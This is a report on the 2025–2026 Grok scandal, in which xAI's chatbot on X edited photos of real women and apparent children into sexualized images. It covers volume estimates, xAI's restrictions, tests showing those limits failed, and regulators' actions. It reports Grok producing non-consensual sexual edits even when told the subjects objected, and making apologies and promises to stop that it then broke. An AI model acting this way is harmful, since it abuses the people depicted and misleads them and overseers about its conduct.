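# The Grok sexualized image-editing scandal, 2025–2026

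## How Grok came to undress people in photographs, and how many images it made (May 2025 to January 2026)

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people to show them in bikinis, underwear or sexual poses. Most of those people were women, and some were children. Grok made the pictures and posted them publicly. Within two weeks it had posted millions of sexualized images, by two separate estimates, and governments, including those of Britain and Malaysia, were asking how this had happened.

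Elon Musk controls the companies involved. His AI company, xAI, develops Grok and by then also owned X, formerly Twitter. His rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026 and has since renamed it, but the reporting from those weeks uses the older name. People can get a public answer from Grok by tagging @grok on X, or talk to it in private on its own website and app.

Nudification means using AI to alter a photograph of a real person so that they appear naked or nearly naked. Non-consensual intimate imagery is a wider category that covers sexual or nude images of a person, real or fabricated, made or shared without that person's consent. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) also includes threats to make or share such images in its definition. Sexual images of people under 18 are child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and many legal systems apply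 that term to AI-generated images too. Most of the people who counted Grok's output used some version of a much looser term, "sexualized image", which included images of people in swimwear. An image can therefore be sexualized in this sense without showing nudity or breaking any law.

### From image generator to "Edit image" button

xAI released Grok in November 2023, and Musk promoted it as less restricted than its rivals. It first offered image generation in August 2024. As Fortune (2024) reported, the new version, Grok-2, relied on Flux, an image model from the company Black Forest Labs, and xAI offered it to paying X subscribers with few guardrails.

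The first reports of Grok undressing people came the following May. *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X* (Maiberg, 2025), published by the technology news site 404 Media, described how users replied to women's photographs with a short request to Grok, which then posted a picture of the woman in a bikini or lingerie in the same thread. Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, had spotted the practice. Grok rejected requests for full nudity. Dozens of users appeared to be involved, and the practice seems to have caught on first in Kenya, according to Newcombe's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect*. When the South African activist Phumzile Van Damme asked Grok on X to explain itself, Grok attributed the problem to "a gap in our safeguards". Because a chatbot generated that reply, it is weak evidence of what xAI knew or intended,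 and X had not commented when the stories ran. Later that month Grok began to turn such requests down, according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*.

In August 2025 xAI added Grok Imagine, a tool for making images and short videos. Its video presets were Custom, Normal, Fun and Spicy, with Spicy meant for sexual content. eWeek's *From Taylor to Scarlett* recounts a test by The Verge in which an innocuous request about the singer Taylor Swift led, after one more step, to a topless video. xAI did not offer Spicy mode for uploaded photographs, but the tool could still produce nude images that looked like particular people. The privacy group EPIC (2025) and 13 other organizations asked the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, to investigate for that reason. In Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026), Tyler Johnston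 of the watchdog group The Midas Project recalled warning in August 2025 that xAI's image generator was "essentially a nudification tool waiting to be weaponized".

X added the "Edit image" button just before Christmas. Users were complaining about it by 24 December, and Musk advertised it on the 25th. It came to the X app first and had reached the website by the 26th, according to Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025). Users could hover over any picture on X, or long-press it on a phone, then type the change they wanted and get a new version within seconds. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) noted that the feature was on by default with no way to opt out, and that X did not notify the person whose picture it was. Artists were the first to object, because anyone could now rework their drawings. Some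 later accounts, including Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026), date Musk's announcement to 29 December, but the posts of the 24th and 25th show that the button was already in use.

### What happened under a photograph

The button was a second way to request an edit. Users had been able to do so by tagging Grok in a reply since at least May, and most of the January reporting describes that method. A woman posts a photograph on X. A stranger replies, tagging @grok and describing a change in ordinary words. Grok's image model produces an altered version, and the @grok account posts it in the same thread, where her followers can see it. Nobody asks her permission. If she finds out, it is probably because the replies show up in her notifications.

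AI Forensics, a nonprofit that investigates online platforms, stresses in *Grok Unleashed Updated* that users could make these images with plain requests, without getting around any safeguard. Fedorczyk (2026), a researcher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, likewise called the mechanism "extremely straightforward" and thought the immediate publication of the images was as serious as the editing.

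Nudification software had existed for years. According to figures collected by Ding and colleagues, an early app called DeepNude had more than 95,000 active users, and a group of 34 such services drew over 24 million visitors in September 2023. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) points out that customers of the commercial sites need only a photograph and a click. Grok therefore did not make the editing itself much easier, but it removed the work around it. Someone using a nudification site had to find it, usually pay, and then post the picture elsewhere if they wanted others to see it. Grok was free until X limited image generation to paying subscribers in January 2026. Before then, most people used it without paying, and verified accounts made only 22 percent of the images that AI Forensics examined. Grok was also available directly under photographs posted on X, and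 it published the results there.

The separate nudification apps were worse in one respect because they would produce full nudes of anybody, as Maiberg noted, while Grok's public replies in May only went as far as showing people in underwear or swimwear. But Grok often posted its pictures directly below the original, whereas a picture made on a nudification site may never reach the person it shows.

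### The first days of January

During the nine days before 31 December, the @grok account posted 311,762 images. Over the next nine days it posted more than 4.4 million, about fourteen times as many. These figures come from *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation that used data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. The reporters tie the jump to 31 December because Musk shared two Grok images that day, one of himself in a bikini and one of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. The timing and Musk's enormous following suggest that his posts may have contributed, but the figures can't separate their effect from that of the button, which was only a week old, or of a trend that was already spreading. The Associated Press, in a story carried by Fortune (2026), attributed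 the change to Grok itself, which late in December "apparently began granting" large numbers of requests to modify other people's pictures.

Julie Yukari, a 31-year-old musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photograph shortly before midnight on New Year's Eve that her fiancé had taken of her in a red dress, in bed with her cat. The next day she saw notifications that strangers were asking Grok to put her in a bikini. She told Reuters she had not worried, because she assumed the chatbot would not do it. Soon nearly naked pictures of her were circulating on X. When she protested there, other users asked Grok for more explicit ones. She described feeling shame "for a body that is not even mine".

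Ashley St Clair, a writer and the mother of one of Musk's sons, said users had made sexualized images from a photograph taken when she was 14. Dawn's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot is facing widespread backlash on X* reports that she threatened legal action.

xAI's answer to Reuters was "Legacy Media Lies". On 2 January Musk was replying to edited pictures with laughing emojis. A post from the @grok account did admit to "lapses in safeguards", as Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, reported, and some outlets treated this as the company's position. The caution about Grok's reply in May applies here too.

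### The counts

Reuters tried to measure the surge on 2 January. Over ten minutes around midday on the American East Coast, its reporters counted 102 requests to put people in bikinis, most of them aimed at young women. Grok complied fully in at least 21 cases and partly in seven more. Reuters said it could not determine the full scale of the surge, or the identities and ages of most of the women. Most of the requests had disappeared from X within 90 minutes.

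In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) analyzed a much larger sample for AI Forensics of about 20,000 images that @grok had posted between 25 December and 1 January at the request of some 8,500 users. The images were not filtered by content. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial AI model, labeled each one for people's apparent sex and age and for "minimal attire", such as underwear or bikinis. Fifty-three percent of the images showed someone in minimal attire, and 81 percent of those people appeared to be women. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and got the same proportions. A check of that size would reveal large labeling errors but could easily miss an error of several percentage points.

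In Bouchaud's sample, 2 percent of the images, or about 400, showed someone who looked 18 or younger. That figure includes 18-year-olds, who are adults, and people in ordinary clothes. Bouchaud checked this group by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15 percent of the sample. A few of the children in the images looked younger than five.

Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher who studies deepfakes, produced a higher estimate that was widely repeated. Bloomberg published it in a story that also ran as The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). Over 24 hours from 5 to 6 January, Oh found about 6,700 images an hour that were "sexually suggestive or nudifying". The five other leading sites for such material averaged 79 new images an hour. Bloomberg's wording doesn't make clear whether 79 is the total for all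 five sites or the average for each. heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* takes it as the total, which makes Grok's output about 85 times as large. If it is the average for each site, the ratio is about 17. The comparison also includes suggestive pictures on X, while the figure for the other sites covers undressing pictures.

Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 images that Grok had posted from 1 to 7 January. One model identified images of women, the other judged whether an image was sexual, and the reporters checked a selection of the results. They concluded that at least 41 percent of the posts were sexualized images of women. Forty-one percent of 4.4 million is 1.8 million. They call the estimate conservative.

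The largest estimate is from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse. Musk sued it in 2023 over its research on X; a court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that it says Grok made in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. It counted an image as sexualized if it was photorealistic and showed a person in a sexual position or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives the full definition. CCDH used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to sort the images.

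The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces a table showing that 12,995 images in the sample, or 65 percent, were sexualized. Each sampled image represents about 231 images on X, which gives an estimated total of 3,002,712 sexualized images, or about 190 a minute over the eleven days. The sample is large enough that chance alone would change the total by only about one percent either way. Errors by the classifier matter more. CCDH reported an F1 score of 95 percent for the classifier, a measure that combines the share of flagged images that were correctly flagged with the share of sexualized images that the classifier caught.

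The figure for children is much less certain because it rests on only 101 images, again multiplied by 231 to give 23,338. For a count of about 100, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly 20 either way, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. CCDH's staff reviewed every image the model had flagged as showing a child, which should have removed most false positives, but the 101 would not include any children the model had misclassified as adults. Appearance was also the only evidence of age. CCDH counted about 9,900 cartoon-style images of children separately.

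### Why the totals differ

The counts differ widely when converted to a common rate. The table also includes an early estimate by Copyleaks, a deepfake-detection company, of about one non-consensual sexual image a minute. The Washington Post reported the estimate on 6 January, and NCOSE's *Grok Still Allows Undressing of Women, Despite New Geo-based Restrictions* quotes it.

| Count | Period | What it covers | Images per hour |
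|---|---|---|---|
| Copyleaks, in NCOSE | One point around New Year | Non-consensual sexual images | About 60 |
| Reuters | Ten minutes on 2 January | Bikini requests met fully or partly | About 170 |
| Oh, in The Star | 24 hours, 5–6 January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 6,700 |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December–8 January | Sexualized images of women | About 8,300 |
| CCDH, in Engadget | 29 December–8 January | Sexualized images of anyone | About 11,400 |

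The two lowest figures are probably too low because the people counting could see little of the traffic. Volume was rising fast, so some of the difference may be real, but a jump from 170 images an hour on 2 January to an average of many thousands across the whole period is hard to believe. Oh's count may be incomplete too. Oh calculated that 85 percent of Grok's images were sexualized. If that share held on 5 and 6 January, Oh's count implies that Grok was posting about 7,900 images of all kinds an hour, while the Tweet Binder data imply more than 20,000. Either those were slow days or Oh's collection missed many posts.

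CCDH's estimate of sexualized images is 1.2 million higher than the New York Times's, and most of the gap can be explained. CCDH started two days earlier, but its total for all images is only about 200,000 larger, so at CCDH's rate of sexualized images the extra days add perhaps 130,000. The Times counted only women. If women made up 81 percent of the people in minimal attire, as in Bouchaud's slightly earlier sample, CCDH's method would have given about 2.3 million sexualized images of women for the Times's nine days. That is still half a million more than the Times's estimate, most likely because CCDH included anyone in swimwear, while the Times used a model to classify pictures as sexual. This reconstruction is rough because it combines three different samples, but it suggests that the two estimates are compatible.

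These counts cover only what the @grok account posted on X. Wired found more explicit material, including videos, on Grok's own website, according to heise online, but nobody has estimated how much. Marsh, writing for the research group AlgorithmWatch in *Sexualized images on X*, reports that the problem of sexualized images on X went well beyond Grok and that X had blocked the group's attempt to study it.

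### Whether the people were real, and whether they had agreed

No study established how many of the images showed real people who had not consented. CCDH did not examine the requests, so its figure of 3 million includes both edits of real photographs and pictures Grok generated from text alone. AFP noted at the time that CCDH gave no number for images made without consent. The Times classified images by what they showed, which cannot establish consent because some people ask for such pictures of themselves. Musk had posted one of himself.

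Later accounts have often dropped the distinction. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, calls all 3 million images "non-consensual" in a summary labeled "AI generated". Red Hot Cyber calls them all sexually explicit, which is wrong because the definition used for the count includes ordinary swimwear.

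There is still good reason to think that a large share of the images were non-consensual. The women who spoke to reporters describe strangers editing their photographs, and the requests Reuters observed were mostly of this kind. Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @grok. Nearly all were replies, and in 97.5 percent of the replies, the person calling on Grok had not written the post they were replying to. But that figure covers every kind of mention, including requests to check a fact, and only about a quarter of the mentions asked for an image. In the separate sample of images, only 6 percent showed a recognizable public figure, so most of the others were probably of ordinary users or minor influencers.

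## What xAI changed, what the public demanded, and whether the limits held (January to December 2026)

The first admission of a problem, the early January post about "lapses in safeguards", came from Grok, not xAI. A chatbot writes each reply to fit what the user has just asked, and a promise it makes in one thread does not change how the system handles the next request. In an interview excerpted in PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*, Ashley St Clair recalled that when she complained about the fake pictures of her, Grok confirmed she did not consent and promised to stop, "and then it continued".

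An exchange on 1 January is a better sign of what people at the company knew. The Californian television station KEYT reported that an X user complained it was "wildly irresponsible" to offer the feature without protecting children, and that an xAI employee thanked them for flagging it.

The next day Musk wrote that he "couldn't stop laughing" at a picture Grok had made of a toaster in a bikini. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk's X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images* reports that he had also called a picture of a SpaceX rocket in a bikini "Kind hot". By then, women were asking strangers on X to stop making pictures of them in bikinis.

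On 3 January Musk changed his tone and warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X repeated this in a statement on 4 January, adding that it removed illegal material, permanently suspended accounts and worked with the police. In *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images of Women*, a running timeline for the technology site Futurism, Harrison Dupré (2026) noted that Musk did not say whether X would pursue offenders or leave that to the people in the pictures. X did suspend some accounts. But the warning did not change what Grok would produce, and it applied only to illegal images. Many of the bikini edits may not have been illegal.

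### The restrictions

X and xAI then restricted the feature in three steps. The table shows what each step was meant to close; testers later found gaps.

| Date | Replies by @grok | "Edit image" button | Grok website and app |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | Open | Open | Open |
| 9 January | Images for paying users only | Open | Open |
| 14 January | No edits putting real people in revealing clothing, worldwide | No such images of real people where they are illegal | No such images of real people where they are illegal |
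| By 19 March | No new limit | No new limit | Grok Imagine for subscribers only |

From 9 January, @grok answered image requests from non-paying users with a link to subscribe. Most of Grok's public pictures had come from these users, so the change could have stopped most of them if they had all given up. But The Verge noted that non-paying users could still press "Edit image" or use Grok's own site, and subscribers could carry on as before. Critics accused the company of making money from the abuse, as Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation of 2 February.

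On 14 January, X said that the @grok account would no longer let anyone, including subscribers, edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also said it would "geoblock", or block by location, the generation of images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothes where such images are illegal. xAI would do the same in the Grok app. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* correctly describes the editing ban as worldwide, since X's statement contains the word "globally", while Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026) describes it as applying only where the images are illegal.

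The geoblock was by far the weaker promise, but it was the only one that covered Grok's own app. X did not say where the geoblock would apply. In places where the law forbids fake nudes but not fake swimwear, the promise did not cover the most common kind of edit. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Americans could still make such images in the app after the announcement.

By 19 March, xAI had restricted Grok Imagine on its website and app to subscribers to its SuperGrok plan. This cut the number of people who could use the tool but did not in itself limit what subscribers could make.

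### Musk's defense

On 10 January, after the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said that all options were open, Musk replied that the British government "want any excuse for censorship". The objection has some force against a national ban on X, which would cut people off from everything else on the site. It is much weaker against the demand that Grok stop making sexualized pictures of people without their consent, which rival chatbots refused to make.

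Musk's other defense, on 14 January, was that he knew of no "naked underage images" from Grok: "Literally zero." This claim covers only what Musk knew, and only naked images. Most of the published evidence about children on X can't refute it, because CCDH and AI Forensics counted sexualized images of children without counting naked ones separately. AI Forensics also found cases in which Grok complied with requests for minors in erotic poses, according to KEYT, but those images did not necessarily show nakedness.

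The evidence from Grok's website is harder to reconcile with Musk's claim. On 7 January, a week before his post, Wired reported that AI Forensics had examined about 800 images and videos recovered from the site and judged that almost a tenth showed photorealistic, very young people in sexual activity. Such material is very likely to include nudity. The researchers could judge age only by appearance, and recovered links are not a random sample, but these limits do little to support a claim of zero. If even one of the images or videos showed someone both underage and nude, Grok had made what Musk said he knew nothing about, though this would not establish whether he had read the report.

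Even if Musk's claim were true, it would not answer the complaint, because an image of a child can be sexual and illegal without nudity. Musk also said that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, and that "adversarial hacking" might sometimes cause exceptions, which xAI would fix at once. AI Forensics had found that plain requests worked without any hacking.

### Pressure from victims, campaigners and senators

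An online creator whose picture users had altered told The Cut that it was "uncomfortable to have that power asserted over you" and compared the experience to a sexual assault. Harrison Dupré reported that other users edited pictures to put women, including a Jewish Holocaust survivor, in bikinis with swastikas on them. St Clair, who sued xAI on 15 January and was also in a custody dispute with Musk, told Siddiqui and colleagues that he could stop the abuse single-handedly and had chosen not to. As evidence, she said he used to show her his messages to xAI's engineers about how Grok should behave.

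In mid-January, a campaign called Get Grok Gone asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, accusing both firms of profiting from material that their own rules forbid. Nearly 30 advocacy groups joined the demand. Three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, had already asked the companies to remove the apps until Musk dealt with the problem, according to Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*. They said his laughing emojis had encouraged users.

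The senators wrote that leaving X and Grok in their app stores would undermine a claim Apple and Google defend in court, that people are safer getting apps from an official store than downloading them directly. They added that both companies had acted quickly, under pressure from the Department of Homeland Security, against apps that let people lawfully report immigration enforcement.

Apple did act, but not publicly. Its 30 January reply to the senators came out only when NBC News obtained a copy. According to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* (2026), Apple found that the X and Grok apps both broke its rules and asked for a plan to improve moderation. It rejected a first update because the changes "didn't go far enough". After another round, it accepted X's version but rejected Grok's again, warning that it might remove the app. It approved a later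 version of Grok as substantially improved.

The Next Web attributes the seemingly inconsistent changes xAI announced in January to Apple's demands. Those demands may have contributed, but governments were also making threats in the same weeks, and the sequence of events in Apple's letter doesn't show which pressure prompted the changes. Google had not shared a response of its own when NBC published the letter, according to iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff*.

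The Atlantic asked many of X's investors whether they endorsed this use of X and Grok, and none had answered by 14 January. Those asked included Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital, BlackRock, Fidelity and the state investment funds of Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

They had little commercial reason to object at that point. Daily downloads of Grok between 1 and 19 January were 72 percent higher than in the same part of December, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower that Siddiqui and colleagues cite, and Musk boasted about the app's rise in the charts. The figures don't separate people who came for the undressing feature from those who had simply heard of Grok in the news. By May, however, SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it warned prospective investors that Grok's permissive modes carried "heightened risks", including non-consensual imagery,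 as IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports.

### Safety work inside xAI

Former employees say the company had few people working on safety and had recently decided to allow more sexual material. Siddiqui and colleagues spoke to more than half a dozen former staff of X and xAI, some anonymously, and obtained internal documents. Two of their sources said that xAI's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. That team's job was to prevent major harms such as users building cyberweapons, so its size doesn't show how many people worked on images. X's own safety teams repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, according to two people, but had trouble finding out whom to contact at xAI.

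X's existing defenses were also poorly suited to the problem. Platforms typically detect child sexual abuse material by comparing uploads with a database of known images, which doesn't contain newly generated ones.

The change in policy began in the spring of 2025. Musk was pressing to make Grok more popular and championed a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spend talking to the chatbot. xAI asked staff who trained Grok to sign a waiver accepting that they would see sexual content. It had previously told several teams to skip such material so that Grok would not learn to make it, but that rule was gone by summer. From that spring onward, one person who worked on the image generator often saw requests to undress people, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90 percent of them. The estimate is one worker's impression, but it is hard to reconcile with the report that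 Grok began refusing such requests in May.

In early December, weeks before X added the "Edit image" button, three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behavior announced that they were leaving. Musk and xAI did not respond to the Post's questions. After the scandal, xAI advertised new safety jobs, including one for building systems to detect abuse and protect children.

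According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), former engineer Devin Kim later alleged in court that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders.

### Tests of the new limits

The limits failed on Grok's own app and website within a day. Wired, Bellingcat and The Verge reported on 15 January that both still produced realistic nude images of real people, including in Britain, as Harrison Dupré noted.

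Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a larger test. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualized or humiliating versions. They told it that the people shown had not consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* reports that Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had warned that the person was vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the images to degrade the person. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests.

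In Reuters' second round of tests, on 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests, or 67 percent, down from 82 percent in the first round. With samples this small, a gap of that size would appear by chance about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. Across both rounds, Grok called a request inappropriate only seven times. In other cases of non-compliance, it returned an error, did not respond or showed a different person. Reuters did not ask for full nudity, so its figures do not cover such requests. It did find that the public @grok account was no longer producing sexualized images in the same numbers as before.

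On 26 January, CBS News tested the free Grok app and the Grok tool for verified users on X, using a photograph of a reporter who had consented. Both tools edited the photograph to show the reporter in a transparent bikini, according to CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* (2026). The app did so from a device in Britain and through connections that appeared to come from Belgium and the United States. Grok's response was that it did not know who the person was and so treated the edit as fiction. That explanation is no more trustworthy than Grok's earlier apology, but such a rule would leave most private individuals unprotected.

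These results are hard to reconcile with Apple's assessment. In its letter, dated two days after Reuters finished its second round, Apple called Grok substantially improved. Either xAI fixed the app in the last days before the letter, or Apple approved a version that still made such pictures.

In another test from early 2026, a male reporter at The Verge had Grok remove clothing from photographs of himself. The app, the chatbot inside X and the website all did it for free, and the website did not require an account. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* suggests that the new filters may have protected only women. Six of the nine Reuters testers were men, which could have raised how often Grok complied in that test, but Grok also put a woman in a bikini for Reuters after being told that she had not given permission.

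Later reports suggest some improvement. In April, NBC News found that users could still get around some of the restrictions, and xAI responded that it prohibits people from using its tools "to undress real people". In June, Wired reviewed hundreds of public links on Grok's website and found dozens of highly sexualized images and videos of famous women, including Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Some had appeared on X only days earlier. The site doesn't show when users made them, so others could have predated the filters. The material disappeared after Wired asked about it.

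Researchers told Wired that the filters added since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people. IBTimes UK reported that such images had become noticeably rarer on X. Users of deepfake forums were complaining about the tighter moderation, perhaps the most convincing sign that it had some effect. Henry Ajder, who has tracked sexual deepfakes for nearly a decade, still judged Grok's protections below the standard of other mainstream tools. In Wired's tests, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude blocked the requests, while Gemini refused one and fulfilled another.

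In November, X said that it had "acted promptly" and that Grok Imagine's protections now aim to refuse any request for "explicit images of minors or real people", as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*. The word "explicit" may not cover bikinis, which the January promise did.

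## Blocks, investigations and new laws outside the United States (January to December 2026)

Blocking Grok was the quickest action a government could take. Indonesia did so first, on 10 January, four days before X announced that @grok would stop putting real people into revealing clothing. The communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called non-consensual sexual deepfakes "a serious violation of human rights". Malaysia's communications regulator suspended access the next day. The Philippines followed on 16 January, citing its laws against child pornography and cybercrime.

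All the blocks ended within about three weeks. The Philippines lifted its block on 21 January, after xAI committed to removing specific tools because of concerns about child safety. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X announced additional safety measures, and Indonesia did so on 1 February. It is hard to tell how effective the promised measures were. Grok was still complying with most of Reuters' test requests in late January, but the testers were in Britain and the United States, and xAI may have applied tighter limits in Southeast Asia.

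On 9 January, Japan's Cabinet Office called in representatives of X's Japanese subsidiary, asked for improvements and gave them written questions. A week later the minister responsible, Kimi Onoda, said X had not replied. The government had raised the possibility of "administrative guidance" under Japan's AI Promotion Act, but such guidance is not binding and the act contains no penalties. India's IT ministry sent X a notice. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said his government was not considering a ban on X.

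Other authorities opened formal cases, which take much longer than imposing a block. Only Canada's privacy commissioner is known to have found that Grok broke the law, and no authority in the table is known to have fined X or xAI over the images.

| Authority | Subject of the case | Latest known step | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, Britain | X's duties on illegal content | Narrowed on 14 October | None |
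| Information Commissioner's Office, Britain | Use of personal data by X and xAI | Opened on 3 February | None known |
| European Commission | X's handling of the risks from Grok | Undecided in early December | None |
| Data Protection Commission, Ireland | X's use of personal data | Opened in February | None known |
| Paris prosecutor | Suspected crimes involving X, xAI and Musk | Judicial investigation opened in May | None |
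| Privacy Commissioner, Canada | Grok's image generation | Findings of 11 June | Breach of privacy law |

### Britain

Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Online Safety Act, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users. X met the deadline. On 12 January Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation into whether X had assessed the risk of people in Britain seeing illegal content, taken steps to keep them from seeing it, and removed it quickly. The investigation also covered the protection of children, including age checks for pornography.

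The Act requires a platform to carry out a new risk assessment before making any significant change to its service, so an obvious question is whether X did so before introducing the "Edit image" button. Ofcom judges whether the company had suitable systems and does not rule on individual images, so it could find against X without deciding which of the millions of pictures were illegal.

If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of the company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, it can also ask a court to order advertisers and payment companies to withdraw from a platform, or internet providers to block it.

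On 9 January Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had left open the possibility of a ban on X, calling the images "disgusting" and asking for "all options to be on the table". Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of the US House of Representatives, called for sanctions against Britain if it went ahead. Musk, who had already accused Starmer's government of looking for an excuse for censorship, also called it "fascist". Ofcom responded in its announcement that it was "not a censor" and that the Act does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries can see. A block under the Act also needs a court to agree that it is proportionate, and Ofcom later said the law sets a high bar because of the effect on freedom of expression. These limits do not fully answer the objection to blocking a whole social network, but censorship is a poor description of the investigation Ofcom opened.

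The Act also barely covered Grok's own website and app. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that the law regulates services where users encounter one another's content, search services, and services that publish pornography. Other users can see a picture that @grok posts in a thread on X, so X's duties apply. In the standalone app, only the person who requested the picture receives it, so the Act generally does not apply unless the chatbot searches the web to produce the picture or the picture is pornographic. Ofcom therefore said it could not investigate the standalone service for creating illegal images. It was still considering a much narrower investigation of xAI over age checks for pornography.

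This left Ofcom without power over the part of Grok where reporters had found the most explicit material and where xAI's January restrictions were weakest. Ofcom said any change to its powers was up to the government and Parliament.

A new criminal offence covers some of the same conduct by targeting users. British law already prohibited sharing or threatening to share an intimate image without consent, whether or not AI had made it, and possessing intimate or sexual images of children. On 12 January the government said that it would bring an offence of creating intimate images without consent into force that week. The offence took effect on 6 February and also covers requesting such an image. Someone who makes one in the standalone app can now be breaking the law even if they show it to nobody, but the offence gives Ofcom no new power over xAI. In January the government also announced plans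 to ban nudification apps.

Ofcom narrowed its investigation on 14 October. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), it had found that accounts not verified as belonging to adults could, under specific conditions, still reach pornography that X was supposed to keep behind age checks. X fixed the problem immediately. Ofcom then stopped investigating whether X had met its duties to protect children from harmful content. It made no finding on those duties and said it might return to them if new information emerged.

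After narrowing its investigation, Ofcom was still examining whether X had met its duties on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. The fault with the age checks was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice of contravention, which must come before any final decision. It said it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

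Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, appeared before members of Parliament six days later. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he acknowledged a perception that the regulator was slow and legalistic, and named X as an example of a company that had changed. He also said of Grok's nudification, "Until we got into the investigation, we did not know; it just appeared." Investigations take time, but the Act relies on companies to assess risky features before release, and Cheshire's account suggests that Ofcom had no warning of this one.

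### The European Commission's case

The European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA) against the largest platforms, opened its case on 26 January. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation covers whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform, including the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's wellbeing. It also covers whether X sent the Commission a special risk report before introducing functions with a critical impact on those risks. The Commission said the risks "seem to have materialised", which is a suspicion rather than a finding.

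Earlier in January the Commission had ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026, according to Belga News Agency's *European Commission investigates Grok over sexual AI images*. The Commission could have imposed temporary measures but saw no immediate need, because X had repeatedly tried to adjust its filters, as heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* reports. A breach could cost X up to 6 percent of its global annual turnover, according to Politis' *'X' Rated*.

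European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised not to leave consent and child protection to tech companies "to violate and monetise", according to AFP's *EU opens probe into Musk's Grok over sexual AI deepfakes* (2026). DW described Brussels as cautious about using its powers against American companies and cited a report in the German newspaper Handelsblatt that von der Leyen's office had delayed the start of the case.

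*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) makes the most detailed public argument that X broke the rules. Very large platforms must report every year on the risks their services create, but none of X's three reports assessed Grok as a risk. X might defend the omission by treating Grok as a separate product from a separate company. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it, and that X should have included it in either case.

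The argument is strongest for the @grok account and the "Edit image" button, which worked inside X, and harder to make for people who used Grok's own app without opening X. But the Commission can find a breach without deciding whether the argument covers the app, because its case is about the functions X built into its platform.

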